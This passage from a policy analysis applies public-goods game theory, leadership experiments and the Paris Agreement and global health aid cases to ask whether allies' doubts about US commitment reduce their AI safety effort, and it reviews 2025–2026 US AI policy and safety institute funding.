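Most real measures fall between these types. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) uses the terms "weaker-link" and "better-shot" for less extreme cases. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most, but the others still count.

Incident reports probably start as complements and become substitutes as they accumulate. A single report of a strange failure may mean little until somebody else reports a similar one. Once engineers understand the fault, another report of it adds much less.

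Protecting model weights looks most like a weakest-link problem, but only if several parties hold comparable models. If only American companies have the most dangerous ones, an ally's security hardly affects whether a thief can get them, so its effort would be worth little even if the leader were perfectly reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies weakest-link reasoning more broadly, arguing that a few prominent incidents anywhere could cause enough unease to deprive everyone of a technology's benefits. If so, an ally has a stake in the safety of every country's AI industry, even where the models are fairly weak.

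Research is harder to classify. If a breakthrough is a best-shot good, as Blomquist and colleagues suggest, an ally that doubted the leader would have more reason to look for one itself. But much of this research needs access to the most capable models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible international safety project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would have its own engineers and computing power but would still get its models through agreements with the leading developers.

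A breakthrough in AI safety also reduces risk only if developers use it. Several countries can compete to find a safety method and only one has to succeed, but every developer of dangerous models has to adopt it. An ally that expects American companies to ignore the method has less reason to fund the research.

Research partners can also do harm with what they learn. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four areas of safety research by how far cooperation might advance capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. The paper is about rivals such as the United States and China, but an ally that no longer trusts the leader might begin to consider the same risks in the work it shares.

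How doubt affects an ally's effort on evaluations depends on what the ally doubts. A British test of a model is worth less if American agencies also test it thoroughly, so doubt that they will do so should lead Britain to test more. But if Britain doubts that anyone in America will act on the findings, that should lead it to test less. A change of policy in Washington could easily create both doubts at once, and it is unclear which would have the greater effect.

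Researchers disagree most openly about standards. Blomquist and colleagues treat developing safety assessment standards as a cumulative effort that needs broad participation, partly because developers may move to countries with laxer rules. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI safety risks, classifies standard-setting as a coordination problem, in which the parties mainly need to choose the same thing. If the standard is a shared piece of writing, an ally can do the leader's share of the work. But if its value comes from everyone using it, an ally that expects the leader to go its own way may prefer to wait, or to agree on a standard with other countries.

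*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and evaluations as areas where even competitors would gain from working together. But they may not trust each other enough to obtain those gains.

### Can trust produce restraint?

In the example, an ally that breaks a joint delay avoids its own costs but gets nothing extra. In practice, it might also win customers from the companies that are still holding back. If those customers are worth 3, the ally will hold back only when *p* is above 0.75. If they are worth more than 6, it will never hold back, because it does better by releasing its model whatever the leader does.

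When both parties are in this position, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Reassurance cannot help and doubt does no damage, because no level of trust would lead either to cooperate. If each would cooperate once it was confident enough that the other would too, they face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Doubt can reduce restraint only if the decision to show restraint is closer to a trust dilemma.

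*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China should each prefer that neither builds superintelligence, and that each would race to build it only if it expected the other to. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that a race for such a weapon could start a war, increase the risk of losing control of the system, and give a few people enormous power at home.

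Read in the usual way, Katzke and Futerman's payoff table gives each state 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it holds back alone and 0 if it races alone. A state would then do better by holding back whatever the other did, which contradicts their description. If the 2 and the 0 are swapped, a state should hold back when 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability it gives to the other holding back. This requires *p* to be above about 11%, or about 5% if mutual restraint were worth 20. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the necessary probability falls as the advantage of mutual restraint over mutual racing grows.

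Such low thresholds depend on assigning a payoff of 0 to a state that holds back alone, only slightly less than it gets in a race. Katzke and Futerman say that a state would regard being at an adversary's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 72%. But a race might be nearly as disastrous, and if racing is worth −15 to both states, the threshold falls to about 38%. The argument gives good reason to think a threshold exists, but little indication of how high it is.

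*GT-HarmBench* classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In its scenario about autonomous weapons, a defence minister gets the best result by accelerating while the rival keeps to a limit. Blomquist and colleagues also describe rival states' choice between safety and offensive AI as a prisoner's dilemma.

Which of these views is right may depend on how dangerous the technology is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

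When the risk is low, the companies cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because either would gain by racing no matter what the other did. When the risk is high, racing without limit is not an equilibrium, because a company that is ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing. At intermediate levels, racing and slowing down are both equilibria. A company's expectations about its rival can decide the outcome only in this middle range.

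In one of their calculations, a company with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If it expects the rival to keep racing after that, slowing down earns it 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, while racing at once earns it 0.3448. It therefore races, though doing so earns only about 1.5% more. If it expected the rival to slow down too after catching up, the company would slow down.

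Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide their progress until they deploy it. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough, because a longer delay lets a company that cheats build a larger secret lead. Doubt about whether anyone can check the leader's compliance can therefore end a slowdown that both companies want.

Their results also suggest that an ally can influence how the leader behaves. In the simplest version of the model, the companies face a constant risk whenever they are ahead of safety knowledge. With the profit figures from the calculation above and safety advancing at half the companies' top speed, racing and pacing are both equilibria at risk levels between 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 60% of that speed, the range falls to between 0.4 and 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a risk level of 0.9. Fudenberg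 and Koh take the speed of safety research as given, so the idea that allies could change the outcome by paying for more of it is only an inference. But an ally that treats *p* as fixed may underestimate the value of its research.

The companies in their model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. They point out that a slowdown would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about harm to other people.

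*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a simpler game whose result also depends on the size of the risk. In each round, two players get 2 each if both choose unsafe development and 1 each if both choose safe development. Over a whole race, each player averages 68 if both always choose the unsafe option, before accounting for the risk of losing everything, and 59 if both always choose the safe one. Mutual safety is therefore better only if that risk is above about 13%. Two players who both think it is lower have no reason to want a joint slowdown, however much they trust each other.

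Allies may refuse restraint because they disagree with the leader about the danger. Their refusal can look like doubt about the leader's commitment, especially when a government finds it more polite to question whether a delay would work than to call it unnecessary.

### Why defence is an imperfect guide

Fear of abandonment has often led military allies to spend more. The differences below are reasons to expect a smaller increase in effort on AI safety, and sometimes a decrease.

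| | Defence alliance | Shared AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Where the threat comes from | Usually an enemy outside the alliance | Largely the leader's own companies |
| Private return | Control of the ally's own territory and coast | Patches for its own systems, expertise, customers' trust |
| Replaceability of the leader | Partial, at high cost and over many years | Partial for tests and research, very low for repairs and restraint |
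| A measurable share | Defence spending as a percentage of GDP | No agreed measure |
| Competition among allies | Mostly over arms contracts | Over customers, investment and access to models |

An ally that doubts its military protector can buy tanks. If it doubts American control of American AI companies, it can strengthen its own networks or restrict the use of those companies' models, but neither measure makes the models safer. Its best response may therefore be to spend more on protecting itself and less on shared safety.

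Military allies' efforts can also be complements. Some forces cannot fight without an ally's transport or intelligence, and the defence of a small country may depend on several governments keeping their word. But a military ally can usually buy and operate some useful weapon alone. Defence and AI safety differ in degree, and the difference may be smaller for evaluations than for restraint.

Competition among allies affects what they are willing to risk. The 5 in the example represents the customers a company may lose by keeping a promise its rivals break. This loss may be smaller than companies fear. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants to a market can often learn from the first company's research and mistakes. If the loss were only 1, the ally would hold back whenever *p* was above about 0.45 instead of 0.6.

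Governments compete for access to frontier AI and for investment. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that middle powers' anxiety about this access has made them less willing to govern AI strictly. It also notes that the British government promised to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment and aligning its business environment more closely with America's.

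This suggests another way fear of losing the leader could reduce safety effort. West Germany bought American weapons partly to keep American troops in the country. An ally that fears abandonment tends to do what it thinks the leader wants, and an American government that demands larger defence budgets may not want stricter AI rules. An ally that wants to keep its access to American models may therefore regulate less to please Washington, even if it has no doubt that the leader would keep its safety promises.

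Without a way to measure each country's share of the work, it is harder to demand a contribution or to prove one. NATO's spending targets are crude, but they let an American president name the countries that miss them. AI safety has no comparable figure, and a government can label many kinds of AI spending as safety work. A leader would therefore struggle to promise support in return for a certain level of effort, and an ally that cut its effort might escape notice.

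### When safety work pays for itself

A serious objection to the idea that doubt discourages safety work is that much of this work benefits its provider whatever the leader does. A government that tests models learns which of its own systems to patch. A company that tests its product may sell more of it. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list reasons for a company to pay for safety even without an agreement with its rivals. Customers may avoid unsafe products, courts may make the company pay for the harm it causes, regulators may fine it, and a bad failure may ruin its reputation.

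Suppose the ally in the example gets a private benefit of 2 from contributing, whether or not the leader acts. This lowers its effective cost from 4 to 2. For the delayed release, the condition 15*p* > 9 becomes 15*p* > 7, so the level of trust needed falls from 0.6 to about 0.47. The other thresholds also change.

| Situation | The ally contributes when | With a private benefit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
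| Either party's effort is enough | *p* is below 0.6 | *p* is below 0.8 |
| Both parties must act | *p* is above 0.4 | *p* is above 0.2 |
| Both must act, and the ally loses 5 if the leader does not | *p* is above 0.6 | *p* is above 0.47 |
| The same, with two other necessary allies who are each 80% reliable | *p* is above 0.94 | *p* is above 0.73 |

The private benefit makes the ally readier to contribute in every case. In the four-party joint delay, the ally now joins if each of the other parties is 80% reliable, because the chance that all three follow through is 0.512, above the required 0.47. So a small national or commercial benefit can matter more than a considerable improvement in the leader's reputation.

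A private benefit of 4 would cover the ally's whole cost. The ally would then always write the testing program, and would guard its weights if it saw any chance that the leader would do the same. It would delay a release only if *p* were above one third, because it could still lose customers by delaying alone. It would delay regardless of what the leader did only if the private benefit were more than 9.

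The size of these benefits is uncertain. Askell and colleagues think the ordinary incentives for safety are weaker in AI than in other industries. Drug companies also gain from selling a product early, but regulation, liability and the market make unsafe products expensive for them. Buyers of AI cannot easily judge how safe a system is, and sometimes its developer can't either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A very large disaster might cause more damage than the company or its insurer could pay for, so the company has little reason to spend enough on preventing one.

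They wrote this in 2019, when few laws dealt specifically with AI. Legal penalties may give companies more reason to invest now. But they warned that these incentives could fail if AI advanced in sudden leaps, because a company might then gain so much from being first that customers' opinions and the risk of lawsuits would hardly matter.

Private benefits are also probably larger for testing models and guarding their weights than for incident reports or restraint. A company that delays a release may avoid a scandal, but only if the model would have caused one and people would have blamed the company.

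## What do followers do when a leader gives little or leaves?

Economists use laboratory public goods games, played for real money, to study how people respond to a leader without complications such as a hostile neighbour or a budget crisis. In a typical version, from *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Gächter and Renner, 2014), four students each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so a student who gave one token lost 0.6, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each student finished the round with 32 tokens if everyone gave everything, and 20 if nobody gave. In half of the groups, one randomly chosen student gave first, and the other three saw the amount before they chose.

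This game is a prisoner's dilemma, so a follower who cared only about money would give nothing whatever the leader did, and trust in the leader shouldn't matter. Each token is worth the same however many are already in the pot, so the players' tokens are neither substitutes nor complements. If followers give less after the leader has given little, they must have a reason other than money, such as a sense of fairness.

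### How closely followers match the leader

Followers give less than leaders. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, pooled the individual decisions from 14 such experiments, most of them at German universities. Players gave 37.9% of their tokens on average in groups without a leader and 50.7% in groups with one. Leaders gave 59.6% and followers 47.8%, or about four-fifths as much. In another meta-analysis of these games, followers gave 79% as much as leaders.

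These averages come mostly from leaders who were fairly generous, so they are less useful for predicting what followers do after a stingy one. For each extra percentage point of tokens that a leader gave, followers gave about 0.7 points more. The simplest of the published estimates implies that followers give about 9% of their tokens when the leader gives nothing, and about three-quarters when the leader gives everything. It also implies that a leader who gives less than about 43% does harm, because followers then give less than people who have no leader.

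Some of this matching may come from leaders responding to what their followers did in earlier rounds, since the groups stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds. A few experiments avoid this problem by asking followers in advance what they would give for each possible amount from the leader. Followers in these experiments also give more when the leader does.

Contributions usually shrink as a game goes on. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, the share of tokens contributed fell by about one percentage point per round without a leader, and more slowly with one. The slower decline depends on a single experiment, but the finding that groups give more with a leader does not.

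The benefit of having a leader seems to disappear in larger groups. Judging by the published coefficients, a leader raised contributions by about 17 percentage points in groups of three, 11 points in groups of four, and hardly at all in groups of six. Only two of the experiments used groups of six, and their players gave around 70% or more even without a leader, which left little room for an increase. Still, followers in the larger groups matched the leader less closely. If governments behave similarly, a leader's example, good or bad, might influence a large alliance less than a small one.

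Leaders gave more than their followers and therefore earned less, a pattern researchers call the leader's curse. American presidents describe something similar when they complain about allied spending.

### Is the leader setting an example or giving information?

A follower may copy a leader out of fairness, or because the leader seems to know more. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated these reasons. At the University of Nottingham, 192 students played 18 rounds in changing pairs and earned £11.52 on average. In each round, a player could keep 40 pence or give it up for an option that paid both players the same sum, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. At 60 pence, even a selfish player gained by giving. At 30 pence, the giver lost 10 pence but the pair gained 20.

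The leader always knew the sum. When the follower did not know it, total contributions were about 50% higher if the follower could see the leader's choice. Followers copied the leader 81% of the time when the leader gave and 92% of the time when the leader did not. Leaders apparently expected this. When the sum was 30 pence, they gave 75% of the time if the follower could see their choice and 15% of the time if not.

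When both players knew the sum, letting the follower see the leader's choice made no significant difference to total contributions. At 30 pence, a third of followers gave after seeing the leader give and none gave after seeing the leader refuse, while followers who could not see the leader's choice gave 27% of the time. Because leaders usually refused, followers who could see the choice gave only 9% of the time.

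The result seems to conflict with the 14 experiments above, in which everyone knew what the pot was worth and leaders still raised contributions on average. One likely reason is that groups in those experiments stayed together, whereas a student who meets a new partner every round has less reason to return a favour.

Allied governments have their own climate scientists, so they learn little about the danger of climate change when the United States leaves a climate treaty. But they may know much less than the US government about an unreleased AI model, and could take American indifference as evidence that the model is fairly safe. An ally might then do less even if it trusted the United States to keep its promises.

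### What followers expect of each other

Gächter and Renner also asked their 96 students at the University of Erfurt how much they expected the others in their group to give, and paid them for accurate guesses. In the first round, followers of generous leaders expected the other followers to give more, and then gave roughly that amount themselves.

The leader's influence was weaker in later rounds. An extra token from the leader raised a follower's forecast of the other followers' giving by 0.37 tokens, while an extra token from those followers in the previous round raised it by 0.52. So if a leader who had given little at first then gave 10 tokens more, followers would expect only about 4 more from each other in that round. Groups that began with low contributions tended to stay low.

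This supports the earlier point that each ally must guess what the other allies think of the leader. A president who rejoins an agreement may find that the allies have become used to one another's low contributions. Likewise, allies that kept contributing without the leader would give each other a reason to continue.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that followers need a leader. Average contributions were 9.64 tokens in groups with a leader and 10.24 in groups without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaders gave more than their followers at first but cut their contributions over time, apparently because they disliked being exploited.

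### Village heads and short-term leaders

Leaders in these games have no authority, since the experimenters choose them at random. *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Jack and Recalde, 2014) tested real leaders in 52 rural communities in Bolivia. The 580 participants each earned 45 bolivianos, about a day's farm wage, and could give some of it to buy environmental books for the local school. In some sessions everyone gave privately. In others, either a randomly chosen villager or the community's elected leader gave first, in public.

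Having the head give first raised the total by about 9 bolivianos per session, from an average of 43, although the estimate is only weakly significant. Among people who gave privately, 38% gave at least 10 bolivianos, the price of one book. Compared with them, followers were 18 percentage points less likely to give that much when the head gave less than 10, and 15 points more likely when the head gave at least 10. An ordinary villager's low contribution had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

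Average giving fell by only about 1 boliviano after the head contributed little, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Only 34 heads led a session, and they chose their own contributions. Jack and Recalde compared sessions within the same village, which rules out that stingy heads lived in stingy villages, but heads who gave little may have differed from other heads in other ways.

Half of the participants could also inspect the books beforehand. They followed the head less closely than the others did, but they still followed, so the head's contribution was probably more than a clue to the books' quality.

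Leadership can also reduce contributions. In *Leadership in a Public Goods Experiment with Permanent and Temporary Members* (Angelova, Güth and Kocher, 2019), 216 participants played in groups of four. Two members of each group stayed together for ten rounds, and the other two moved to another group after every round. Participants gave an average of 11.5 of their 20 tokens when everyone gave at the same time. The average was 10.2 when the permanent members gave first, a drop that may be due to chance, and 7.5 when the temporary members gave first.

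Temporary leaders gave little at the start, and the permanent members then gave less too. For each token less that the temporary members gave, the permanent members gave about 0.8 tokens less. They almost ignored what the other permanent member had done in the previous round. This situation may be familiar to allies that deal with a new American administration every few years. But a president has four years in office and some reason to protect the country's reputation, whereas these leaders never faced the same group in the next round.

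A leader who gains more than the others from the shared good may be no better at raising contributions. In a laboratory experiment in Munich, half of the players earned twice as much from the pot as the rest. Average contributions were no higher with a leader than without one, whichever kind of player the experimenters appointed to lead.

### The American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has each country set its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, and it left in November 2020. The United States rejoined under President Biden three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

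After the first US exit from the Paris Agreement, no other country left and several promised more, although the students' behaviour would suggest that they should have promised less. In late 2020 China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060, and Japan and South Korea by 2050. The European Union raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 40% to at least 55% below 1990 levels. In *Why Paris Agreement Matters*, the journalist David Wallace-Wells notes that many analysts had expected Trump's election to be a devastating blow to the agreement. He attributes the growing ambition to other causes, including extreme weather, climate activism and the falling price of renewable energy.

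The American exit may have done harm despite these promises, since governments might have promised more if the United States had stayed. Many also expected Biden to win the election and rejoin, and a target for 2060 requires very little of the government that announces it.

The theory also gives a reason to expect a small response. In the defence example, each extra unit of defence was worth less than the one before, so an ally had reason to do more when the leader did less. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage however much the United States emits. A self-interested country should therefore cut emissions about as much after an American exit as before it, especially if wind and solar power are cheap enough to be worth building anyway.

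Money for poorer countries is easier to compare. President Obama had promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, and had delivered $1 billion when Trump stopped the payments. In the fund's next round, in 2019, other governments pledged about $9.8 billion, up from roughly $7 billion in the first. Britain and Germany each doubled theirs. The increase was larger than the $2 billion the United States left unpaid, although nobody knows how much of it was a response to the American exit.

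The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement came at a worse time. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new emissions targets. In September China promised to cut emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035, which many climate analysts considered too little. The European Union agreed on a 90% cut by 2040, but allowed its members to meet part of it by paying for reductions abroad. European governments were also worried about energy prices, struggling industries and the cost of rearmament, and they had begun to weaken some environmental rules before Trump returned. The American exit may have made weak targets easier to defend, but those worries alone could explain them.

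### Does an exit lower public support elsewhere?

If the United States withdraws, another government might keep its climate policy but lose voters' support for it. *Disapproval of Climate Policy Dismantlement* (Kenny, 2023) examined what people in 38 countries thought of Trump's plan to withdraw in early 2017, when some observers feared that other states would follow. But people's opinions about an American withdrawal do not show whether they want their own government to do less in response.

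Survey experiments come closer to answering that question. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* reports one in which 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States read randomly chosen information about other countries' efforts to reduce emissions. The title states the conclusion. But China and the United States are the two largest emitters, so their citizens may care less about what other countries do than the citizens of a small country whose climate depends almost entirely on the large emitters.

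Some other survey experiments have found that support for costly climate policies hardly depends on whether other countries contribute. But in two more recent studies in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, people were more willing to support such policies when other countries adopted them too, both because they thought joint policies would work better and because they cared about fairness. Both motives could lower support after a large country left an agreement, though people may react differently to a country that abandons an agreement than to one that has not yet adopted a policy.

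Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow* reports on surveys in the United States and Argentina. Supporters of the president took withdrawal as evidence that the Paris Agreement was less valuable, much as the uninformed followers in Nottingham took a leader's refusal as evidence about the money. Republicans who read that the United States would leave also became less supportive of international law. In Argentina, support for international law and other agreements fell when people expected a withdrawal, mainly for human rights and security institutions. Views on climate change in general changed less. Leaving one agreement may therefore also damage cooperation on quite different subjects.

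### Who replaced American money for global health?

In January 2025 the United States also gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and began to cut its health aid. Health aid is a stricter test than emissions targets, because other governments could have replaced the money almost at once.

When the United States cut its health aid in 2025, Britain, France and Germany cut theirs too. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated that health aid from all donors fell from about $50 billion in 2024 to about $39 billion in 2025. American aid fell by more than $9 billion, or about two-thirds. British aid fell by nearly 40%, French aid by about a third and German aid by about an eighth.

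The WHO did somewhat better. The United States had been its largest contributor, giving about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023. In May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%, and China promised $500 million over five years. That is about $100 million a year, less than a sixth of what the United States had been paying. The members still approved only $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than the WHO had originally proposed. The 20% increase was also part of a plan from 2022, so they would probably have considered it even if the United States had stayed.

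The same happened at the Global Fund, which pays to prevent and treat AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. At its fundraising conference in November 2025, the United States pledged $4.6 billion, down from $6 billion in 2022. Other donors pledged just under $7 billion, down from more than $8 billion in 2022, although some had not yet announced their contributions.

The timing of these donors' cuts suggests that the American exit was not the main cause, although the cuts resembled the behaviour of followers in the laboratory, who gave less when the leader gave less. To control their deficits, France and Germany had already begun to reduce their aid budgets in 2024, when the United States was still paying. If the American exit had been the main cause, the cuts should have started in 2025 and fallen mostly on the programmes that the United States had left, but they affected foreign aid in general.

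Britain's cut is more closely connected to American policy. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that aid would fall from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for a larger defence budget. He gave the threat from Russia as the reason, but he was also under American pressure to spend more on defence. A government with a fixed budget can respond to doubt about one shared good by spending less on another. Doubt about American protection may therefore have reduced Britain's contribution to global health, even if ministers did not consider what the United States was doing about health.

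The American cuts also made the remaining money more valuable in some places. A clinic that has lost half its funding may need the other half more than before, and that would give other donors a reason to give more. But if the clinic cannot stay open on half its funding, their money achieves little. Other governments therefore had reasons both to replace American aid and to withdraw their own, and the totals don't show how often each outweighed the other.

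### From students to governments

Laboratory experiments can show a cause more clearly than either of these cases, because the experimenters decide at random who has a leader. Any difference between the groups must then come from the leader or from chance. In these experiments, many people give less after a leader gives little, even when the leader's choice doesn't change what their own contribution is worth. Theories based only on self-interest leave out this reaction, but ministers or the voters they answer to may well share it.

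The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to governments. A student who gives too much loses a few euros, while a government that does so may lose an election or have to close hospitals. The day's wage at stake in Bolivia mattered more to the participants, but they had just received the money for filling in a questionnaire. Governments also decide slowly, with advice from officials who are supposed to calculate the national interest. This might make governments less likely to copy a leader out of resentment, though it would not stop them from using the leader's behaviour as an excuse.

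In most of these games, the leader also has no more tokens than anyone else. When the United States leaves a shared effort, the others lose its example and a large part of the money or technical ability. A game with a simple pot of tokens cannot show whether they can replace that money or ability.

The followers in these experiments also usually saw what the leader had given before they chose, whereas an ally often has to commit itself before it knows whether the leader will act. Some followers in Nottingham did have to guess the leader's choice, and the effect depended on whether they knew the sum. Those who knew it gave 42% of the time when they had to guess and 35% when they could see the choice. For those who did not know it, the figures were 34% and 50%. An experiment closer to the allies' position would let the leader make a promise and ask followers to give before they learned whether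 the leader had kept it.

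## How have US allies responded to doubts about American commitment to AI safety?

Since early 2025, America's allies have had to decide how much to do for AI safety while American policy has kept changing. President Trump's officials openly opposed international rules, so allies that expected no help from the United States with them were relying on its stated position. Access to American models was harder to predict, because the administration interrupted it twice in 2026 and allowed it again within weeks each time.

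### Reasons to doubt Washington

The first two international AI summits, in Britain and South Korea, concentrated on safety. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, the United States refused to sign the closing statement, and Vice President JD Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that Britain also refused to sign, and that the statement discussed AI ethics. The refusals therefore reveal little about what either government would do about a dangerous model.

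A few months later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Allied testers now had to work with an agency that, as Kraus points out, was also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty probably gave allies more cause for concern than the new name.

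The first interruption of access came in June 2026, days after Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had some of its safeguards removed and went to a limited group. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that on 12 June, Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it turned off both versions for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

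Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. By 1 July the Commerce Department had agreed to let both versions return, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

Allies could draw opposite conclusions from this. After an American company warned officials that researchers could get around a model's safeguards and use it to find and exploit unknown software flaws, the government forced the developer to withdraw the model within days. British testers need someone in Washington to take this kind of action. But the order also treated allies as outsiders. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, one of its two legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the model.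 Lutnick nevertheless applied the order to every foreigner, and read literally it covered the British government's testers.

The second interruption, which lasted 17 days, began in September when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from those testers. Neither episode broke a treaty or, as far as is known, a formal promise to Britain. They mattered because British officials had planned their work around access that Washington could stop.

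An ally might also compare these restrictions with American sales to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that none of these chips had shipped by May and that Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. Even so, the approvals may have suggested to allies that Washington could put commercial interests ahead of security.

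At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that discussions of AI must not "drift toward global governance". After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the same month, Trump explained his lack of interest in closer cooperation by saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI* contrasts these remarks with the wishes of many other governments. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) wrote that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi.

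### Reasons to trust it

Trump and Xi agreed on a hotline for warning each other of high-risk AI incidents. US allies would benefit if a warning stopped an accident from spreading, though they would depend on one of the two governments to pass the warning on to them.

The American government has also continued to test models. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to let federal agencies test new models for 30 days before release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that some technology companies had lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period. Compliance is voluntary, but later that month, at the government's request, a second developer released its new models only to a small group of partners. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes the review as "strident" and puts "voluntary" in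 quotation marks.

The administration's budget plans are further evidence of this. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by more than a quarter, excluding projects that Congress had added. But it asked to increase CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The money would pay for studies of Chinese models and tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, among other things.

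An organisation's name is a poor guide to whether it works on AI safety. In June 2026, NIST removed the word "Safety" from the name of a consortium that had brought together more than 280 organisations. The consortium still has one group working on chemical and biological security and another drafting standards for testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

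Allies should worry more that CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Congress began asking why in August. American agencies can use unpublished findings to protect American systems, but the rest of the world can't use them. A public good has become, at best, a club good for the allies Washington chooses to share the results with. An ally that looked only at the American testing budget would miss this change.

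The center has also lacked steady leadership. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and the center still had no permanent head in November. By then it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump's preferred term for AI.

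In October the administration was reportedly planning to move three senior officials from the US AI testing agency to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that testers closer to the president may get more attention and money. The move could help an ally such as Britain, because a warning from its testers might reach someone with the power to act on it. But that person might be Kratsios, who wants no foreign say in American AI policy.

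The midterm elections in November 2026 gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, and one Democrat was rewriting a bill to require more reporting of safety incidents. However, the Democrats' majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. American policy may become friendlier, but an ally that plans its spending several years ahead can't count on that.

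### What the safety institutes can spend

The United States spends proportionally less than Britain on public testing of AI models. This is the opposite of the pattern in NATO, where the largest member spent the biggest share of its income on the common defence. The American center gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute's share of total government spending.

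| Country | Date | Funding for its institute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | $10 million a year (FedScoop) |
| United States | Fiscal years 2025 and 2026 | A further $10 million loan, spread over both years (IFP) |
| United States | Fiscal year 2027 | $28 million requested (Gates and Szakal) |
| Britain | 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute (Kraus) |
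| Britain | Late 2026 | About $80 million a year, from the Associated Press' ratio |
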